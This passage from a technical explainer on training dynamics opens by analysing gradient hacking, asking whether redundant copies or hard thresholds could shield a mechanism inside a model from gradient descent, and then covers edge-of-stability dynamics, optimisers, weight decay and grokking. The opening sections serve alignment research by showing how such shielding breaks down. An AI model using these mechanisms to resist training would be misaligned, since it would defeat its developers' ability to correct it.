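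Leo Gao, who wrote the post, objected that gradient descent doesn't change one weight at a time and could update both copies. The commenter replied that a weight's gradient is still zero if changing that weight alone has no effect. Both statements are true. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, but it calculates each weight's change from that weight's partial derivative. If all of these derivatives are zero, plain gradient descent changes nothing.

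Gao's objection works better against another design, in which the model passes on the copies' shared output when they agree and performs badly when they differ. Gao compares gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. A random change is unlikely to alter both copies in the same way, so it makes them disagree and the algorithm rejects it. Gradient descent can move them together. For example, let the copies output x and y, and let the loss be

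½((x + y)/2)² + 4(x − y)²

The second term penalises differences between x and y. At x = y = 1 the loss is 0.5. A mutation that lowers only x to 0.8 raises the loss to 0.565, so a genetic algorithm rejects it. But both partial derivatives are 0.5, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both copies to 0.95, which keeps them equal and lowers the loss to about 0.451. A much steeper penalty can make this joint movement slow or unstable, because it adds curvature.

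The contrast also depends on mutation size. Lowering x alone to 0.95 reduces the loss to about 0.485, so the genetic algorithm would keep that change. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that a simple genetic algorithm with very small mutations follows the gradient on average. This kind of redundancy therefore protects against large random changes much better than against small ones.

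### Testing Gao's proof

Gao also offered a proof that no reasonable way of combining two copies can shield them from gradients. Let C(f₁, f₂) be the combined output when the copies output f₁ and f₂. Suppose that both partial derivatives of C are zero whenever f₁ = f₂. Now let g(x) = C(x, x), the combined output when both copies output x. By the chain rule,

g′(x) = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

for every x, so g is constant. As long as the copies agree, what they compute has no effect on the combined output.

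The chain rule requires C to be differentiable where the copies agree. Gao allows exceptions only at countably many points, but a ReLU network can have a kink along the entire line f₁ = f₂. One example is min(f₁, f₂), which Gao mentions in the exchange. When the copies agree, raising only one leaves the minimum unchanged, but raising both increases it.

The conclusion still holds for such networks because of the path property that Bolte and Pauwels proved for backpropagation. Along the line where the copies agree, the two slopes the software returns must add up to the true g′(x) at almost every x. For the minimum of the two copies, g′ is 1, and libraries return either ½ for each copy or 1 for one and 0 for the other. If the software returned zero for both copies everywhere on the line, g would be constant, just as in Gao's proof. This assumes exact arithmetic and a function without jumps.

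More seriously, the proof considers only functions that block gradients at every point where the copies agree. Protecting a mechanism in its current state requires the gradient to be zero only at the current point. The commenter also pointed out that the original proposal had no dedicated component for comparing the copies.

### How long redundancy lasts

Let a and b be the probabilities that each copy acts on a given example, and suppose the loss is 1 if at least one of them acts and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then

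L = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

At a = b = 1, the slopes for a and b, which are 1 − b and 1 − a, are both 0. Removing either copy leaves the loss at 1, as the commenter claimed. But lowering both by t lowers the loss by t². Gao's proof doesn't rule this out, because the gradient is zero at a = b = 1 but not at other points where a and b are equal.

The point a = b = 1 is the same kind of saddle as the one in the ab model, and small disturbances grow in the same way. If one copy weakens slightly, the other copy's slope becomes positive and gradient descent weakens that copy too, which increases the first copy's slope. If both copies start at 0.999 and the learning rate is 0.01, both are gone after about 700 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to 1 only doubles the time, to about 1,400 steps.

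Weight decay can provide the disturbance. If it multiplies a and b by 0.999 at each step, the first step takes them from 1 to 0.999, and decay keeps acting on them after that. An example on which only one copy works also gives that copy a gradient. Minibatch sampling doesn't disturb the copies if both work on every example, because every example's gradient is then zero. Corlouer and colleagues also cite work in which SGD noise made neurons redundant, so noise may sometimes create copies instead of removing them.

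More copies can make the protection last much longer. With n copies, the loss is 1 minus the product of (1 − a), (1 − b) and so on. Near the saddle, these terms grow like the weights in Rawal and DeWeese's analysis. The approximate times below again assume a learning rate of 0.01. In the middle column, every copy starts at 0.999 with no weight decay. In the last column, every copy starts at exactly 1 and weight decay multiplies it by 0.999 at each step.

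| Copies | Steps until removal, no weight decay | Steps until removal, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 260 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 450 |
| 4 | 50 million | 620 |

Without weight decay, each extra copy multiplies the time by a large factor. With it, extra copies add only a few hundred steps, because decay weakens all copies at once, regardless of their gradients. In a real model, the times would also depend on how much the mechanism raises the loss and on what else uses the same weights.

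Suppose instead that each copy has a hard threshold, so it acts if its parameter is above 0.5 and does nothing otherwise. Starting from a = b = 1, lowering both parameters to 0.6 leaves the loss at 1. The loss is now flat even when both parameters move together, so a small disturbance doesn't grow. Weight decay would still switch off both copies after about 690 steps, when the parameters fall to 0.5.

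In this case, though, the protection comes from the thresholds, since a single copy behind a threshold would also have zero gradient. Gao makes the same point in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, arguing that if such functions are allowed, one might as well use a staircase function and skip the second copy.

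## Curvature, finite steps and real optimisers

In the example of two copies that must agree, a penalty of 4(x − y)² keeps the copies equal while gradient descent moves both at a learning rate of 0.1. If the 4 becomes a 6, any small difference between the copies grows at every step. Each step still heads towards x = y, but it is too long for the curvature and overshoots so far that the copies end up further apart.

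### The threshold at 2/η

Take the loss L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Its slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x(new) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is below 1/η, x moves towards the minimum without crossing it. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, x overshoots but lands closer to the minimum than before. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and x alternates between sides of the minimum, landing further away each time. With η = 0.1 and S = 24, the factor is −1.4, so ten steps make x about 29 times larger and the loss about 840 times larger.

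With many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness S, reaches the threshold first. The penalty on the two copies has a curvature of 16 in the direction that separates them, or 24 if its coefficient is raised from 4 to 6. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, which lies between these two values.

Optimisation theory turns this into a guarantee called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least

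½η(2 − ηℓ)‖g‖²

which is positive only when ℓ is below 2/η. The lemma suggests that training should fail wherever the sharpness is higher, which is also why raising the curvature on purpose might slow later training.

### Networks train at the threshold

Neural networks often reach the threshold and keep training there. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer (an attention-based image-recognition network) on part of CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on all the training data and so has no minibatch noise. With their learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200.

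The sharpness rose from the start and reached 200 near step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as the calculation for ½Sx² predicts, and the loss went up, but training didn't diverge. The sharpness quickly dropped below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness began to rise again. The cycle repeated, and from about step 3,600 a second eigenvalue was also hovering near 200. The loss rose and fell over short stretches but decreased over the long run.

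This regime is called the edge of stability. According to Cohen and colleagues, the rise in sharpness remains unexplained. The fall that follows is better understood, and a small example shows how it can happen.

### A valley with steep walls

Let the loss have three trainable parameters, x, y and K:

L = −(a/2)(x + y) + (K/2)(x − y)²

When a is positive, this is a valley whose floor, the line x = y, slopes gently downhill. K sets how steep the walls are. On the floor, the partial derivatives for x and y are both −a/2 and the derivative for K is zero, whatever the value of K, so the walls don't affect the gradient there. First-order reasoning predicts that the parameters will move along the floor and that K will never change.

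Now let d = x − y be a small gap. One step of gradient descent gives

d(new) = (1 − 2ηK)d

K(new) = K − (η/2)d²

The gap grows if K is above 1/η. (The sharpness on the floor is 2K, so this is the usual threshold of 2/η.) With η = 0.1, K = 12 and a starting gap of 0.01, the results are:

| Step | Gap x − y | K | Loss from the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 12.00 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
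| 15 | −1.53 | 11.88 | 13.8 |
| 18 | 3.71 | 11.14 | 76.7 |
| 20 | 4.96 | 9.41 | 116 |
| 22 | 2.78 | 7.22 | 28 |
| 25 | −0.16 | 6.75 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.0008 | 6.75 | 0.000002 |

K barely changed for the first ten steps. Then the gap grew large enough to push K below 10, after which the gap shrank and K settled at 6.75. At the rate given by the gradient at the starting point, 0.000005 per step, K would have taken about a million steps to fall by 5.25, but it took about 25. The sum x + y rose by exactly ηa at every step, so the first-order prediction for movement along the floor was right throughout.

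Training can therefore respond to curvature that can't be determined from the gradient at a point. The Hessian on the floor includes this curvature, but a second-order approximation made there also predicts the wrong outcome. It treats the steepness as fixed at 12, so it predicts the gap will grow forever. The fall in K comes from multiplying K by d², which is a third-order effect.

If x and y are exactly equal, they stay equal and K stays at 12, so the response never starts. But a tiny gap between them is enough to start it, because the gap grows by 40% per step. A starting gap of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, delays the response by only about 96 steps.

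Recovery isn't guaranteed either. If K starts at 20, the gap triples at each step and pushes K below zero by step 8. The walls then slope downwards and training diverges.

### How oscillation lowers sharpness

The same thing happens in a general loss. Suppose the weights are a distance z from a point w on the valley floor, in the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

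∇L(w + zu) ≈ ∇L(w) + zSu + ½z²∇S

The term zSu causes the oscillation, but its effects largely cancel over two steps because z changes sign at every step. The last term does not cancel, because z² is positive on both sides of the valley. This term contains ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness, so each step against the loss gradient also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, reduce the process to two equations. Let e be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then

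z(new) ≈ −(1 + ηe)z

e(new) ≈ e + η(α − ½βz²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary progress on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. When e is positive, the oscillation grows until ½βz² exceeds α, at which point the sharpness starts to fall. Once e is negative, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again. The steep valley has α = 0, so K fell once and stayed down. In the vision transformer, α was positive and the cycle repeated. The equations assume a single unstable direction. Damian and colleagues prove that in this case, under further conditions, the equations track gradient descent closely.

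As in the steep valley, the oscillation needs a disturbance to start it. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) shows how the oscillation can develop too late in a valley that gets steeper along its floor. While the valley is still shallow, the gap shrinks exponentially. By the time the valley becomes too steep, the gap is so small that training continues far past the threshold before the walls have any effect. In one experiment, the eventual correction was so large that training diverged. Adding a slight constant sideways slope to the loss prevented this. Berthier conjectures that a disturbance of this kind is necessary in general, and real training has many possible sources, including rounding errors and minibatch noise.

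### Predicting the average path

Even with one unstable direction, the exact oscillations are sensitive to small changes in the starting point, and with several they are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues predict only the path that remains after averaging the oscillations out, which they call a central flow. Averaging the expanded gradient removes the zSu term, because z averages to zero, and leaves

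dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of z². To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value of σ² exactly balances the tendency of the sharpness to rise. Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the equation becomes gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. At the threshold, the central flow follows the gradient with the part that would raise the sharpness removed.

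In the vision transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement in five other kinds of network, including a recurrent network and a small transformer trained to sort sequences.

Central flows also help separate the three questions that first-order reasoning can confuse. At the edge of stability, the gradient still determines the next step exactly, but most of that step goes across the valley and the following step largely undoes it. The loss may rise on any given step, but it never rises along the central flow, so long-run progress is steady even when the recorded loss is erratic. In this regime, a single gradient is a poor guide to where training is heading, and averaging the weights over recent steps gives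 a better one.

An earlier correction to gradient flow, implicit gradient regularisation, works less well here. Barrett and Dherin proposed in 2021 that gradient descent with finite steps approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², which penalises large gradients. On the loss ½Sx², one can compare it with the exact factor by which a step multiplies x:

| Curvature S | Real factor | Gradient flow | With the gradient penalty |
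|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/η | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2/η | −1.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The correction improves the prediction at low curvature but worsens it at the threshold, because a smooth flow in one dimension can never cross the minimum. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that the correction slightly improved predictions during stable training but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

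Central flows have limits too. Their derivation is informal and takes the observed ceiling on sharpness as given. Their predictions get worse at large learning rates and after large spikes in the gradient, and tend to be worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. Replacing GELU with ReLU also makes them worse, presumably because the derivation needs smooth third derivatives. Computing a central flow takes so much computation that the researchers tested only small networks. The method covers only full-batch training, whereas almost all large models train on minibatches.

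### Extensions in 2026

Berthier derives the central flow more systematically by treating the loss as a steep valley plus ε times a gentle slope, where ε is small. The weights flip from side to side at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes roughly 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow is the limit as ε goes to zero. This is still not a proof, and Berthier also assumes that the path stays in the stable region.

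His analysis also explains why the fluctuations can persist. With one unstable direction, the cycles usually die down in real networks. When a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, generally no steady oscillation holds both in place, so the oscillation has to keep changing.

Other models keep more of the detail that central flow averages away. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a rod and describes how the rod's midpoint and length change. On a toy loss with many minima of different sharpness, gradient flow settles into the nearest minimum, however sharp it is. Gradient descent bounces until the sharpness falls to 2/η, and rod flow reproduces this behaviour. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces the overshoot that central flow leaves out when sharpness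 first crosses the threshold.

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that central flow is approximately rod flow averaged over the cycles in sharpness, and extends both flows to momentum and Adam. In tests on three small image networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than gradient flow did. With Adam, they were 20 to 30 times closer than the equivalent of gradient flow on two of the networks and about six times closer on the third. The tests used Adam's common settings, but only 5,000 images and a squared-error loss. Extending the flows to minibatches is an open problem.

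### Minibatch noise

With minibatches, the average update still points along the full gradient, but a single update may not. A first-order prediction of the loss from the full gradient is right on average for small enough steps. At larger steps, minibatch noise adds the same kind of second-order penalty as stochastic rounding.

Noise can also make training unstable even when the average curvature is below the threshold. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses 0 and 15x². Their average is 7.5x², which has a curvature of 15. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so full-batch gradient descent is stable and halves the distance to the minimum at each step. If each step instead uses one example chosen at random, about half the steps leave x unchanged and the rest multiply it by −2. After 20 steps, x is typically about 1,000 times larger.

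*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses how SGD keeps the sharpness of the full loss below 2/η. Batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. It is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches. A developer who checks only the full-batch sharpness could therefore conclude that training is stable when it is already at the limit of stability.

Noise also affects where training ends up. Random displacements across a valley average to zero, but their squares have a positive average, so they lower curvature through the same third-order term as regular oscillations. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* cites work that derives a form of implicit gradient regularisation for SGD, which penalises the size of the minibatch gradients. The penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

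### Momentum

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past gradients:

m(new) = βm + (1 − β)g

The update is then −η times the new m. At the common setting β = 0.9, the latest gradient has only a tenth of its total effect on this step, and the rest is spread over later steps. A prediction of the next update therefore has to use m instead of g. If the gradient has just changed sign, m may still have the old sign, in which case the update raises the loss to first order.

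If the gradient stays the same for a while, m approaches g and momentum makes little difference. If the gradient flips between g and −g, most of it cancels. The average settles into flipping between values of size

(1 − β)/(1 + β) × g

which is g/19 at β = 0.9. Momentum therefore weakens the oscillation across a valley by a factor of 19 without slowing steady movement along it. The threshold for full-batch training rises by the same factor, from 2/η to 38/η.

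With minibatches, momentum can have the opposite effect. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) finds that batch sharpness settles at 2(1 + β)/η for large batches but at 2(1 − β)/η for small ones. These formulas are for the other common form of momentum, which adds each new gradient at full weight. At β = 0.9, the two levels are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. Random noise doesn't cancel from one step to the next as a regular oscillation does. The small-batch level is what one would expect if momentum simply multiplied the learning rate by ten, as this form does for steady gradients.

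### Adam's rescaling

Adam divides out most of a gradient's size, so a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves a parameter almost as far as a steady gradient of 1. So if all the gradients are steady, the predicted fall in the loss is about η times the sum of their absolute values, not of their squares.

Adam's average step depends on how consistent the gradient is, because it is roughly η times the mean gradient divided by its root mean square. Take the steep staircase built from ReLU units, with a slope of 0 for 99% of inputs and 100 for the rest. Its average slope is 1, so it doesn't slow plain SGD on average. With Adam and one example per step, the root mean square is 10, so the average step is only about a tenth of η. Under Adam, a steady gradient a million times smaller than the staircase's average would move a parameter about ten times as fast, so an erratic gradient can limit a parameter's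 movement much more than a tiny one does.

Dividing by past gradients gives Adam a second way to stabilise itself. When the steps are too long for the curvature, the weights oscillate, the gradients grow and the divisor grows with them. The steps then get shorter until the oscillation dies down. As the gradients shrink, the steps lengthen again. This feedback works even if the curvature is fixed, whereas plain gradient descent needs the curvature to change in order to stabilise itself.

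Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove versions of this for simple losses. They also measured the curvature along the direction of Adam's step, scaled so that the stability limit is 2. In full-batch training, it stayed close to 2 whenever Adam was at the edge, across several kinds of network up to GPT-2 medium. The largest rescaled curvature in any direction was sometimes well above 2, apparently because the gradient has almost no component in some very curved directions. At the edge, consecutive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, so a two-step forecast made from the first gradient can be wrong even about the second gradient's direction.

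This feedback may help explain why second-order models can work better than the edge of stability would suggest. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) finds that quadratic approximations made at points along a pretraining run predict training. A fixed quadratic cannot reproduce the fall in sharpness that keeps plain gradient descent stable, but Adam's changing divisor can keep training stable without that fall.

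The learning rate also has a different effect at the edge. Cohen and colleagues studied a simplified optimiser that divides every parameter's gradient by the same running average. Once it reached the edge, the actual step multiplier averaged 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever learning rate the developer set. A higher learning rate instead pushed training more strongly towards low curvature. This could slow training at first, but it eventually led to flatter regions where the optimiser took longer steps.

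### Clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient g before the optimiser uses it. If ‖g‖ exceeds a chosen limit c, clipping multiplies g by c/‖g‖. For plain gradient descent, the update keeps its direction but gets shorter, and the predicted fall in the loss becomes ηc‖g‖ instead of η‖g‖². The shorter step also makes the first-order prediction more accurate.

With minibatches, clipping can change the direction of the average update. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 100 on 1% of minibatches and −0.5 on the rest. The average is about 0.5, so SGD lowers the parameter. If c is 1 and this is the only parameter, the average clipped gradient is about −0.49, so SGD raises it. Clipping at 1 would also cut the average gradient through the staircase from 1 to 0.01. Adam would undo most of that reduction because it divides by the size of the clipped gradients.

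Clipping also slows the flattening of steep walls. In the valley with K = 12, if c is 1 and the slope a is very small, the gap bounces at about 0.07 instead of growing to nearly 5. Each step lowers K in proportion to the square of the gap, so K takes about 8,800 steps to fall to 10, compared with about 20 without clipping. For thousands of steps, training continues in a valley that would be unstable without clipping.

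### Weight decay

In AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. A prediction of the next update has to include the resulting movement of −ηλθ. To first order, this movement changes the loss by −ηλ(g·θ), so weight decay raises the loss whenever scaling up the weights would lower it.

Each step of weight decay is usually tiny, but it always pulls weights toward zero. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient loses half its size in about 23,000 steps. A prediction that leaves out decay can therefore be accurate for the next step but wrong over the full run. This cumulative effect is also why researchers consider weight decay a possible cause of late generalisation.

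L2 regularisation instead adds λθ to the gradient. With Adam, this is not equivalent to weight decay, because Adam rescales the added term too. If a weight has no other gradient, λθ is small and steady, and Adam turns it into a step of nearly the full learning rate. At the same learning rate, a weight of 1 would reach zero within a few thousand steps, almost regardless of λ.

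## Grokking and the delay between fitting and generalising

Grokking is a rise in test performance that comes long after the model has fitted its training data. One candidate explanation is the cumulative effect of weight decay.

### The original experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock do at 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. The network had about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half.

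Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. Results up to step 50,000 would have suggested that the network had memorised its training equations and learned nothing about division.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On another table, which combines permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the equations took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, removing five points multiplies the time to generalise by five to eight. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise together.

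Most of these experiments used weight decay, which more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes the researchers tried. But Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin, so weight decay can't fully explain delayed generalisation.

### Gradual change before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so the sums wrap round. It does this at five frequencies, which differ in how many times the numbers go round the circle, and picks the answer that best fits all five. Removing any one of the five from the output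 increased the loss a lot, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

The researchers then reanalysed the training run with two new measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. The excluded loss removes those five and is measured on the training data, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

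| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Memorises; the five frequencies are unused |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises, weights shrink |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Memorised answers fade, weights shrink sharply |

The circular algorithm was in place well before the test loss dropped. For 8,000 epochs, both loss curves were flat while the network steadily replaced one way of fitting the training data with another. The parity networks described earlier also made progress that their loss curves didn't show.

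These measures are more useful for explaining a run than for predicting one. The five frequencies came from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracks grokking well for modular addition and a different one does so for multiplication.

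### Drift among solutions that already fit

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has three weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which it fits perfectly whenever

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3

Only the weights (1, 1, 1) add other numbers correctly.

Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)² and training has reached the weights (3, 0, 0). The loss and its gradient are zero there, so plain gradient descent would stay there. If we add weight decay, with the learning rate and the decay both 0.01, each step also multiplies every weight by 0.9999. The first step lowers w₁ to 2.9997 and leaves the other two at 0. The sum is now slightly below 3, so the loss gradient raises all three weights equally. Within a few hundred steps, w₁ is falling by about 0.0002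 per step and the others are rising by about 0.0001.

Each step multiplies the differences between the weights by 0.9999, so the distance to (1, 1, 1) halves in about 6,900 steps. The last column shows the results of testing the model on all 1,000 ways of adding three digits, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Step | Weights | Training loss | Distance from (1, 1, 1) | Sums correct |
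|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.45 | 5% |
| 6,900 | (2.00, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.00005 | 1.23 | 10% |
| 23,000 | (1.20, 0.90, 0.90) | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 46,000 | (1.02, 0.99, 0.99) | 0.00005 | 0.03 | 100% |

Accuracy stays at 5% for the first 5,000 steps, while the distance shrinks by 39%. Accuracy rises late but not abruptly, so the example reproduces the delay in grokking better than the sudden jump.

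The gradient gives each update exactly here, provided that it is the gradient of the full objective, which is the training loss plus ½λ times the sum of the squared weights. At (3, 0, 0), that gradient is (0.03, 0, 0). Over the run, the full objective falls from 0.045 to 0.015, while the training loss rises very slightly.

A model can keep changing after its loss has settled. A flat test curve may not stay flat, either. Test data play no part in the updates, and accuracy can stay the same while the weights move a long way, so a flat curve is weak evidence that the model has finished learning.

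Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two phases occur for a broad class of smooth losses when weight decay is small. The weights first move almost as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of points where the loss gradient is zero. Then, over a time of about 1/λ, they drift along that set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.)

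This is why a short run can mislead. However many steps a run lasts, a small enough decay makes no visible difference by the end, yet the same decay makes a large difference if training continues for long enough. With a decay of 0.0001 in the three-weight example, w₁ is still about 2.998 after 1,000 steps but very close to 1 after 10 million.

Musat proved a similar result and checked it on small networks learning modular addition. The networks' updates matched the norm-reducing direction most closely while test performance was improving.

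The evidence that solutions with smaller norms generalise better is experimental; neither proof shows it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that as the weight norm grows, the training loss typically falls and stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on test data until its norm falls. Guided by this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

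But later experiments found grokking even while the norm rose, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a falling norm might favour generalisation. They suppose that a network can contain two circuits that get the training answers right, one by memorising them and the other by a general method. The general circuit develops more slowly but is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both exist, training can lower the full objective by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

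A memorising circuit needs larger weights with each extra training example, but a general circuit doesn't, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough subset of its data. In experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the subset was below a certain size. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, which the theory also predicts. The subset contained no new examples, so the network didn't lose the general method by learning something else.

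Near the critical size, a network might end up generalising only partly. At least six of 200 runs clearly did so, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. This evidence is weaker because few runs showed partial generalisation and the theory allowed for it without requiring it.

The reversal is among the best evidence for any explanation of grokking, since it confirmed a surprising prediction. But the theory relies on weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete because grokking also happens without it. They suspect gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. They also do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to develop.

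In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the speeds of memorisation and generalisation separately in small transformers. They timed how long a network took to memorise random labels containing as much information as the training answers, and how long it took to learn modular division in a way that generalised. Memorisation sped up more than generalisation as networks grew. Small networks therefore generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise all the data, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal.

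Grokking began at a network size consistently offset from the crossing point, so the match was not exact. But the fitted curves also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, which give larger tables. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

### Leaving the linearised regime

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and a rising weight norm. It argues that the network first fits the data in the linearised regime, where its internal features barely change, and only later learns features that generalise.

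One task was to learn a quadratic function that depends on a single direction in the input. When the input has 1,000 dimensions, a linearised network needs on the order of a million examples to learn the function, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of a thousand. With a dataset between those sizes, the linearised fit has a low training loss but a high test loss, and the test loss improves only when the features change. A forecast based on the initial gradients can therefore be accurate early in training but badly wrong about the end of training.

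Scaling a network's outputs by a constant supports this explanation. A large constant keeps the network in the linearised regime for longer and lengthened the delay, while a small constant removed the delay. Changing this constant alone also eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights have the same linearising effect, which may be why Liu and colleagues found a connection between weight norm and grokking.

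Still, this account doesn't say why deeper networks, or those trained with cross-entropy, often need weight decay to leave the linearised regime.

### Scores that grow until the softmax rounds

Rounding may partly explain the delay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a network with perfect training accuracy can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores. With two options, if the right answer leads by 5, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both scores makes the lead 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.000045, but the network's answers stay the same. In networks without bias parameters, scaling up the weights scales up the scores. Prieto and colleagues found that once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine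 similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

This growth delays generalisation because most of each update goes into increasing confidence. It can also stop learning through the rounding mentioned earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score leads by about 17, the exponentials of the other scores are too small to change the softmax sum, and the gradient for the right answer's score becomes exactly 0. The true gradient is tiny but not zero, so in this case the software's gradient is wrong.

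Prieto and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy rose until rounding errors set in, which happened later when the softmax used 64-bit arithmetic. With less data, the errors set in before test accuracy began to rise. This may explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when training on half the table, while Nanda and colleagues, using 30% of theirs, did not.

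Two interventions support this account. The first replaces the softmax's exponential with a function that grows only linearly. Networks that had been stuck then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially. The second removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. One transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

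These experiments are strong evidence that growing scores cause much of the delay in networks trained with cross-entropy. But growing scores can't explain every case, because endlessly scaling up the outputs doesn't reduce a squared-error loss, which Kumar and colleagues used. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits of the kind that Varma and colleagues describe. Grokking probably has several causes that produce similar-looking curves.

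### Weight-decay clocks and grokking without decay

Two papers from 2026 give precise accounts of the delay that seem to conflict. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculates how long the drift takes for models whose outputs are linear in their weights:

delay ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) × log(starting distance / final distance)

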